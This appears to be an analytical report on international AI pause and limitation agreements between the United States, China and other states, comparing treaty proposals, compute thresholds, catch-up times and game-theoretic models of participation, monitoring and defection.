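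Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has only two countries, a leader and a follower. He uses it to examine Plan A, a scenario from the research group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All countries, with the United States and China first | NATO members and China, and probably others | Two countries |
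| How soon others catch up | About 6 months if the United States stops alone, perhaps a couple of years if China stops too | China is about 7 months behind the United States | A follower 6 months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped |
| What members limit | Size of training runs, concentrations of chips, and some research | Size of training runs, with a ceiling that rises in stages | All research that makes AI more capable |

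The entries in the first row differ because Scher and colleagues make a political judgment about what two great powers can impose on others, Finke sets up a scenario, and Gan simplifies to make his model solvable. The differences do not come from conflicting measurements.

### Which states could build dangerous AI

The number of states that matter depends on how large a training run must be before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, though a developer might get half of that in practice. These figures allow a rough estimate of the chips and money needed for a 100-day training run.

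| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 120 | $3.7 million |
| 10²⁵ | 1,200 | $37 million |
| 10²⁶ | 12,000 | $370 million |
| 10²⁷ | 120,000 | $3.7 billion |

These costs cover only the chips. A developer also needs buildings, electricity, data, skilled staff, and many smaller experiments before the main run. Still, if dangerous AI needs only 10²⁴ operations, almost any state could afford the hardware. If it needs 10²⁷, a rich state could pay, but it would have to obtain 120,000 chips from an industry concentrated in a few countries.

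The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks as developers find better algorithms and data. As a hypothetical example, if training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years, and the chips would cost about $45 million instead of $3.7 billion. An agreement that needed only a few members when it was signed could then need many more, whereas the threshold in the experiments described earlier was unknown but fixed.

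Governments can slow this spread by controlling chips, so the list of capable states depends partly on policy. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers there. A state that develops no frontier models can therefore still matter, because it houses chips that others rent.

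An agreement's success also depends on which suppliers join. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* notes that Japan supplies essential materials and equipment for chipmaking, South Korea dominates advanced memory, and China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. If enough suppliers joined, they could keep chips away from states that stayed out, but a supplier outside the agreement could undermine it.

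President Trump has suggested that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). This fits the assumptions of Scher and colleagues and of Finke, who expects non-signatories to have much less capability, though not a negligible amount. If Trump is right, the two states could stop most of the dangerous work at first. How long that would last depends on how fast other countries progress and whether the two could make them comply.

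The evidence on compliance is mixed. The Standard describes two groups of countries forming around the United States and China. Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 37 members. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia and Singapore had further AI contacts with Beijing within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration. Countries like these could hardly defy Washington and Beijing if the two acted together. But at present each uses its influence against the other, and Pax Silica is not binding.

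### How soon outsiders would catch up

Estimates of how far China is behind the AI frontier are fairly similar. Scher and colleagues say that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

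The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a very different estimate for hardware, saying that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The estimates need not conflict, since a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, renting better ones abroad, or learning from the leader's work. Bessent was also defending a policy of restricting chip exports.

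A lag of six months does not mean that a follower would need six months to reach a leader that stopped. Some of its speed may come from copying. In Gan's model, the follower moves forward each month by the sum of two amounts:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level).

The second term represents knowledge spreading from the leader. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for a model that can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, for a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts 0.058 below the leader and closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from it, which adds 0.0062 in the first month. Its own research adds only 0.0014. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. At its first-month pace it would take less than eight. If no knowledge spread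 from the leader, the same equations would give about 20 months.

Gan took the 12 months, like the six-month lag, as an assumption from the AI Futures Project. He chose the two sources of progress to fit both figures, and that choice produces his result that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. A follower that could keep its pace without any help would need closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues give. Whether it needs six months or at least a year therefore depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. The estimates of the lag do not show this, because they compare models made while the leaders were still advancing.

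In Gan's model, a pause shortens the time a follower would need to catch up. He assumes that both countries' stocks of chips keep doubling every six months, even though neither uses them to make AI more capable, so after two years each has 16 times as many. Because of diminishing returns, he assumes that 16 times the chips makes research only four times as fast. A follower that secretly resumed work after those two years would need 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, instead of 12. A follower that had as many chips as the leader from the start would need 4.4 months.

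The lag between leading companies and their followers may become harder to see. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker. If leading companies keep their best models private, comparisons of released models will understate their lead. Followers would also have less to learn from, which should slow them down.

Much less is known about developers outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest developer would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years. They add that it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

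Finke looks at how quickly a state outside the agreement could build the necessary facilities once it had the chips. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months. He therefore recommends that a state be allowed to withdraw after four months' notice, so that members could respond before an outsider caught up. This notice period would be shorter than most, ranking in the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that other researchers had examined.

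Finke thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes justify leaving an agreement under the law of treaties. An agreement that included every state capable of frontier development when it took effect might therefore lose members because of a state that became capable later.

### How much limitation would be enough

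Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

The rule on chips makes the rule on training harder to break. Under the same assumptions as the table of costs, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A cheater would have to combine many small groups of chips to exceed the limit in a reasonable time. Fifty groups could do it in about two weeks if they worked together without losing efficiency, and their chips would cost $25 million.

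These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues explain that "nobody knows what scale of training" would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and that setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous. They therefore choose a figure that they hope is well below the dangerous scale, which means members may give up more than they need to.

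Even a low ceiling would weaken over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the ceiling would match DeepSeek-R1's within about 15 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect such research. This would be harder than counting chips because researchers can work on algorithms without a large building or a visible power supply.

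Finke, by contrast, accepts that the ceiling on computation in his agreement would limit development but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. The two proposals use the same kind of limit but differ on whether it would be sufficient.

Other proposals measure restraint in different units. Plan A would cap capability at the level of top human experts. Amodei wants to limit speed. Because he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, he would require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for new models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A limit of one kind may correspond to very different limits of another. Nobody can say how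 much computation would produce a model at the level of top human experts, so a state could obey a ceiling on computation and still exceed Plan A's capability limit.

### Whether there is a danger point

The proposals also differ on where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they fear progress would then become uncontrollable. In 2025 they cited independent experts whose median forecasts for that point ranged from 2028 to 2033. Plan A would allow development to continue to the level of the best human experts. Amodei thinks AI building its successors with no human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised", but that present systems cannot do it. He wants to pace the work that leads there, with people still involved.

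Expert estimates of the overall risk do not settle where to set a ceiling on AI training. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That estimate concerns AI far beyond its present level. To choose a ceiling, negotiators would need to know which training run would lead to disaster, and the estimate does not show that.

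Some Chinese advisers doubt that there is a general danger point at which AI development should slow. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, called AI a human-built engineering system and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. He thinks evidence and markets should set the pace of development.

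Amodei partly agrees with Gong about the nature of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and release their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, there may be no single amount of computation that is dangerous for everyone, because a careful developer could be safe at a scale where a careless one would not be. But Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from Gong, since he thinks safety work needs more time than the present pace allows.

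Xue Lan, who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a difficulty for both sides. Gao's rule would then be hard to apply in time, because a developer might find out only after building a system that it could rewrite its goals.

Gan's model has no sharp threshold at all. In it, the monthly risk of catastrophe is

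[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *F* is the level of capability, *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and *h* and *k* set how dangerous each level is. The first term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet, and it disappears during a pause. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later risk by almost two thirds.

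In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on his scale, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Even a risk that rises smoothly might therefore look like a threshold when viewed over the whole period. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, and repeats the analysis with 25 percent, but he warns that his numbers are not estimates of real risks.

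If the danger depends on safety knowledge, the necessary limit changes over time. Better algorithms make a given amount of computation more dangerous, while better safety methods make a given level of capability less dangerous. An agreement would need a way to decide when to raise the limit. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment specifies conditions under which it would end entirely because it had achieved its purpose.

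Finke considers several rules for raising the ceiling. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers might spend the waiting period preparing to race when it ended. A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen, though governments might disagree with it or see it as a threat to their sovereignty. Companies would also have reason to satisfy the wording of any condition without making AI safer. He recommends that members first agree to a fixed period and set up an organization to specify the conditions at the end of it. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This lets states sign before they know how much restraint they need, but it postpones the disagreement.

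### Where governments and companies stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to limit AI development. Their officials discussed the subject during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid and constructive. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House refers to "super intelligence", its term for AI in general, while the Chinese government refers to AI.

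In early November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, though the two sides announced no major breakthrough.

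The dialogue's progress since then is uncertain. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, gave November 27 as the date of the next round. In December, Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It said that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

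Even if the talks succeed, their agenda would fall far short of the limits in the draft treaties. Gong wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Both steps could give the governments a better idea of where the danger lies, but neither would require a state to stop training larger models.

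Both governments also have reasons to distrust calls for restraint. Trump has said that he and Xi want "moderate regulations" but also that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. Bessent insists that the United States must stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts in China who see the American debate over slowing down as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may see an American proposal for a ceiling as a way to lock in the current ranking, whatever the evidence of danger.

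American policy may change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI law, though the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Unless other countries followed, these measures would limit only American companies. In Gan's model, a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing.

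Companies have gone somewhat further than governments, but mostly without binding themselves. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei describes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says his company has slowed its internal development, putting it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal. Meanwhile, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

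## Whether uncertainty would undo an AI agreement

McBride's joining rule takes two inputs, the cost-to-stake ratio and the probability of each possible participation threshold. Nobody has measured either for AI, so the next example uses only invented numbers to show which facts would matter most.

### Forty states and three sets of odds

Suppose 40 states could eventually build dangerous AI, and joining an agreement costs each of them 5 percent of what it would gain if the agreement averted a disaster (a cost-to-stake ratio of 0.05). A state joins if it sees at least a 5 percent chance that its joining will decide whether the agreement succeeds.

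If the number of states needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, each of the first ten joiners has a 10 percent chance of being pivotal. Ten states join and stay in, and the effort is certain to succeed. None of them needs assurance that the others will join, because even a state joining alone has a 10 percent chance of being enough. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, the chance of being pivotal falls to 2.5 percent and no state joins, although each would gain 19 times its cost if all 40 did.

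Most proposals for an AI agreement assume that a few states matter much more than the rest, which suggests uneven odds for how many states are needed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that two states are enough, a 20 percent chance that it takes three, 10 percent for four and 6 percent for five. The remaining 14 percent is spread evenly over 6 to 40, at 0.4 percent each. Five states join, because the fifth has a 6 percent chance of being pivotal and a sixth would have only 0.4 percent. The agreement then has a 14 percent chance of failing.

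Five members are fewer than would be best for everyone. If the other 35 states also joined, each would give up 0.05 of its stake and gain 0.14 of it. But no single outsider has a reason to join unless it would give up less than 1/250 of its stake. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since one state is never enough by itself, but it would not take much trust to leave it. A state that thinks there is a 10 percent chance that exactly one other will join, and otherwise expects none, already has a 5 percent chance of being pivotal, which is enough to offset the 0.05 of its stake it would give up.

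The table shows the largest stable number of members for other costs.

| Cost-to-stake ratio | 1 to 10, equally likely | 1 to 40, equally likely | Uneven odds | Chance of failure with uneven odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| 0.08 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With uneven odds, participation falls one member at a time instead of collapsing at a single point. The possibility that 40 states matter does little harm as long as most of the probability is on the first few.

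### Why participation might collapse

The stake in these calculations is an average, so it depends on how likely a state thinks the disaster is. Suppose that holding back means giving up half a percent of everything a state values, and that the disaster would destroy all of it. If the state puts the danger at 10 percent, the ratio of sacrifice to stake is 0.05. If it puts the danger at 1 percent, the ratio is 0.5, and it joins only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being pivotal. If it puts the danger at a quarter of a percent, it stays out even if it is certain to be pivotal. Arguments about how many participants are needed therefore cannot persuade a government that denies the danger, and if that government runs one of the two largest states, the agreement probably fails.

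A state could also lose far more than half a percent of everything it values by restraining itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. If those losses came to 3 percent, the ratio at a 10 percent danger would be 0.3. Only two states would keep to the agreement, with an even chance of success.

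Smaller states have the weakest reason to join. The fifth member in the example passes the threshold by one percentage point, and a state that believes the great powers can handle the matter without it has no reason to contribute.

No one knows the odds, either. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, players who did not know the odds tended to give less than players who did. If the fifth state thinks its chance of being pivotal is anywhere from 2 to 10 percent, and cautiously acts on the lowest figure, it will stay out. The first two states might think their chance is anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and would still join. This kind of ambiguity therefore makes an agreement lose its outer members before its core members.

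### Why a small agreement might hold

The example treats the five states as interchangeable, so the chance of success falls from 86 to 80 percent if any one of them leaves. This understates how much the largest states matter. If the United States and China were both indispensable and only the other three were interchangeable, losing one of those three would still lower the chance by 6 points, but losing the United States would lower it from 86 percent to zero. The United States would then hold back even if that meant giving up the equivalent of 80 percent of its stake. Uncertainty about how many small states are needed barely changes a large state's incentive to hold back, provided that state is sure its own participation is essential.

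States may also have more at stake than the risk of rogue AI. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment, misuse by criminals and instability between nuclear powers, so a government could support it without believing that AI might escape control. For comparison, Finke cites a remark attributed to President Kennedy that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. A state that put the danger from AI at one in three, and would give up half a percent of what it values by holding back, would have a ratio of 0.015. Finke says beliefs this strong persuaded states to accept international inspection of their nuclear facilities, which was unprecedented at the time.

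He assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would be about equally worried, partly because states that negotiate one probably share the concern. That assumption is reasonable for studying how an agreement should end, but it doesn't help answer the earlier question of whether states that are not yet worried would negotiate one.

### When a defector pulls ahead

In McBride's game, a player who stays out avoids the cost of contributing and shares the benefit, but she gains no strength from others' restraint. In a race for superintelligence, a state that broke away might gain strength because others held back. Each state would therefore have to consider what it could win by breaking away, as well as whether its participation is pivotal.

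*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a simple estimate. If winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times what a state has under an agreement, and racing carries at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, a state should defect only if it thinks its odds of winning are at least about 3 to 1. This matches a calculation in which losing is worth nothing, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. Two rivals cannot both be right to expect a 74 percent chance of winning. But the same document notes that for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times what it has under the agreement. At 2 times, a 56 percent chance of winning would justify defecting, and at 10 times, an 11 percent chance would.

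Fear can lead a state to race just as ambition can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. The number of possible developers matters here in a way that the joining game does not capture. If every other capable state had a 5 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75 percent with two such states, which is too low to make the United States race, but about 14 percent with three, which is high enough.

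Katzke and Futerman nevertheless conclude that the situation is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The argument for racing depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if it did, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, a system that escaped control could overwhelm the state that built it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. Both states would then prefer that neither build it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

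That is encouraging, but it follows from payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose as an illustration. A government that expected to keep control of the system and protect its project from attack would put a much higher value on racing alone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, calculate when the change from one game to the other occurs. Two states each choose to pause, which makes the eventual system safe, or to race, which gives a better chance of winning but a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. By their formulas, if the two are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and small differences in capability matter a great deal, the states fall into one of three situations:

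- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, so they need assurance.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the measure of uncertainty about the technology lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state that cannot be confident of winning by sprinting has less reason to sprint. So uncertainty about who would win can make restraint easier, but that is different from uncertainty about how much restraint is enough.

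An unequal race adds a fourth situation. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, and catastrophe costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races anyway, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more optimistic about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up.

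### When one careless developer is enough

Under McBride's threshold, some states can stay out without spoiling the result, but an AI agreement may not allow this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful that team was. If a reckless team wins, the other teams' restraint achieves nothing, much as in the Vienna experiment where the lowest contribution decided the outcome.

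The risk of disaster depends heavily on the number of teams. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and dropping all safety precautions gives a team as much advantage as the largest possible difference in capability. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five, and 90 percent with ten. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk that matters only if it wins.

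In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know each other's capabilities exactly, because a team that discovers a close rival cuts corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this finding by allowing for luck, so the faster state is more likely, but not certain, to win. Two states may then learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Publishing both states' capabilities is safer than letting each know only its own, except when even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

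None of these models includes uncertainty about how many states must show restraint, and there appears to be no published model of an AI race that does. Armstrong and colleagues vary the number of teams, but every team knows how many there are. The other race models have two players. Roussel and colleagues leave a version with more states to future work and expect that it would allow less room for a pause.

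The closest work comes from general games about shared risk. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* mentions the spread of AI as an example. Its players are unsure how many cooperators are needed and can pay to learn more. But it deliberately leaves out differences between players, repeated dealings and communication, and its defectors do not gain a lead. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) fixes the number of contributors needed and makes the danger uncertain. Some of its players pay to find out how great the danger is, and contribute only if it exceeds their own tolerance. Governments that disagree about AI may behave somewhat like this, though they cannot pay to learn the true danger.

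### How long a two-state pause could last

Gan models the most favorable case, in which everyone knows that two states are needed. The agreement in his model can still fail, which shows that knowing the number would not be enough.

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at a further 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing lowers it by 0.8. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. A country that advances secretly and is never caught gets 3.2, while its rival, which pauses, gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma.

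With monitoring, inspectors may discover a secret advance in time for the other country to restart, which returns both to the race. Cheating then yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it fails, so a country complies if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 32 percent. This deterrence condition is surprisingly weak, because at that threshold a cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Inspectors must have that chance of detecting the advance before the follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, so the less time the follower needs, the more intensive the monitoring must be.

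Under the participation condition, each country will pay no more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement compared with racing. At the price Gan assumes, the two conditions can both hold only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

The follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause, and less as both countries accumulate chips.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Will both pay? |
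|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Under Plan A, it would have to last five years.

The date depends on inputs that Gan chose, and he presents the values of 1 and 4 as illustrations, without evidence. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause he studies. If it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. With a one-month delay in restarting after a violation, the agreement ends earlier, at month 14.8. If chips double every three months instead of six, it ends at month 10.9.

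Two of his assumptions favor the agreement. He gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that time also shrank as chips accumulated, the agreement would end at month 12.4. He also assumes the follower is far behind in computing power. If it had as many chips as the leader, no agreement could start at the assumed price.

The game also makes the agreement look more fragile by treating being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final stage first, because the follower's own research is slow.

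The game also complicates the argument that vast stakes protect an agreement, because greater danger makes countries want an agreement more but weakens the only punishment that enforces it. In the full simulation, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause only 2.3 percent. The game sets the risk from a race at 40 percent, and at that level a country that catches a cheater gains by restarting. At 80 percent, restarting is so dangerous that the country would rather keep waiting, and a cheater who knows this has no punishment to fear. The threat to restart becomes believable only after both countries have done 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

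Doubt about other countries can be added to the game with one further assumption, which is not Gan's. Suppose the two countries pause but there is some chance that a third will go ahead, and that this would raise the risk under the agreement from 10 to 20 percent, the same increase as if one of the two had cheated. If the chance is 14 percent, the figure left over in the uneven example, the agreement lasts about 16 months instead of 19. If it is 50 percent, the agreement lasts about eight months. Above roughly 80 percent, the two countries would not start a pause, because it would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the inspections. On these numbers, moderate doubt about outsiders shortens a two-power agreement without preventing it. The calculation probably understates the harm, because it leaves the payoffs from racing and cheating unchanged and excludes any strategic gain by the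 third country.

### What each remedy would change

Proposed remedies differ in which quantity they alter, and a remedy that works under one set of odds can be useless under another.

Making restraint less burdensome lowers the cost-to-stake ratio. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 40, lowering the ratio from 0.05 to 0.02 would bring in all 40 states. With the uneven odds it would bring in no new states, since the sixth would still see only a 0.4 percent chance of being pivotal. The five members would not pay outsiders to join, because each new member would need a payment of 0.046 of its stake and would be worth only 0.02 to the five combined. The sanctions that Scher and colleagues propose could be more practical, because a threat that works costs little to carry out.

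There are other ways to reduce the burden of an agreement. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that reveal how the chips are being used, so that more safe work could continue with fewer inspections. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such pacts can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard races because it has little to lose, so this kind of bargain suits it.

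Verification reduces doubt about what the other parties are doing and lowers the gain from cheating, so it matters most where a defector could pull ahead. It does not change the odds of where the threshold lies. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how advanced it is, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that knowledge raises the danger if a small lead is decisive. Verifying that chips are idle without exposing research results would avoid some of this danger.

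An agreement can also require safety research in addition to a pause. In Gan's game, if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the cooperative outcome becomes safer. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

A limit on capability, such as Plan A's ceiling at the level of top human experts, affects both the members' costs and the odds on how many states are needed. If the ceiling is well below the danger point, an outsider that catches up with the members is still some way from that point, so fewer states may need to join. Suppose a stricter ceiling doubles the members' costs, raising the ratio to 0.1, but changes the odds to 60 percent that two states are enough, 25 percent that it takes three, 12 percent that it takes four and 3 percent that it takes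 more. Four states then join, and the risk of failure falls from 14 percent to 3 percent. Nobody knows how far below the danger point any particular ceiling lies, but a stated limit may still be useful as a target, as it was in Brown and Kroll's experiment.

Warning signs can change the stake and the odds in opposite directions. An alarming incident that raised a government's estimate of the danger from 1 to 10 percent would cut its ratio from 0.5 to 0.05, enough to expand an agreement from two members to five. But if the incident came from a small developer using modest hardware, it would suggest that many states matter. If governments then thought any number from 1 to 40 was equally likely, the same incident would leave the agreement with no members.

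Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but a government can found an institute without giving up any capability.

Entry conditions make the treaty depend on each signatory, as in the five-player example. If the treaty requires five members, including the United States and China, any one member's withdrawal reduces the chance of success from 86 percent to zero. Without that condition, for most members, withdrawing would lower the chance by 6 percentage points. The condition gives the core members more reason to stay, but a 14 percent risk of failure remains even if they all do.

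A second treaty among the outsiders could reduce that risk. Suppose the five are already bound, and a group of other states agrees to hold back only if enough of them sign. Each signature adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success, so at a cost of 0.05 the smallest group that gains is 13. Together they cut the risk of failure by 5.2 points, from 14 percent to 8.8. If one of them left, the other 12 would no longer gain and would stop holding back, so none has reason to leave. A fourteenth state would do better to stay out. But each of the 13 gains only 0.2 percent of its stake, so a slightly higher cost or lower estimate of the danger would break up the group.
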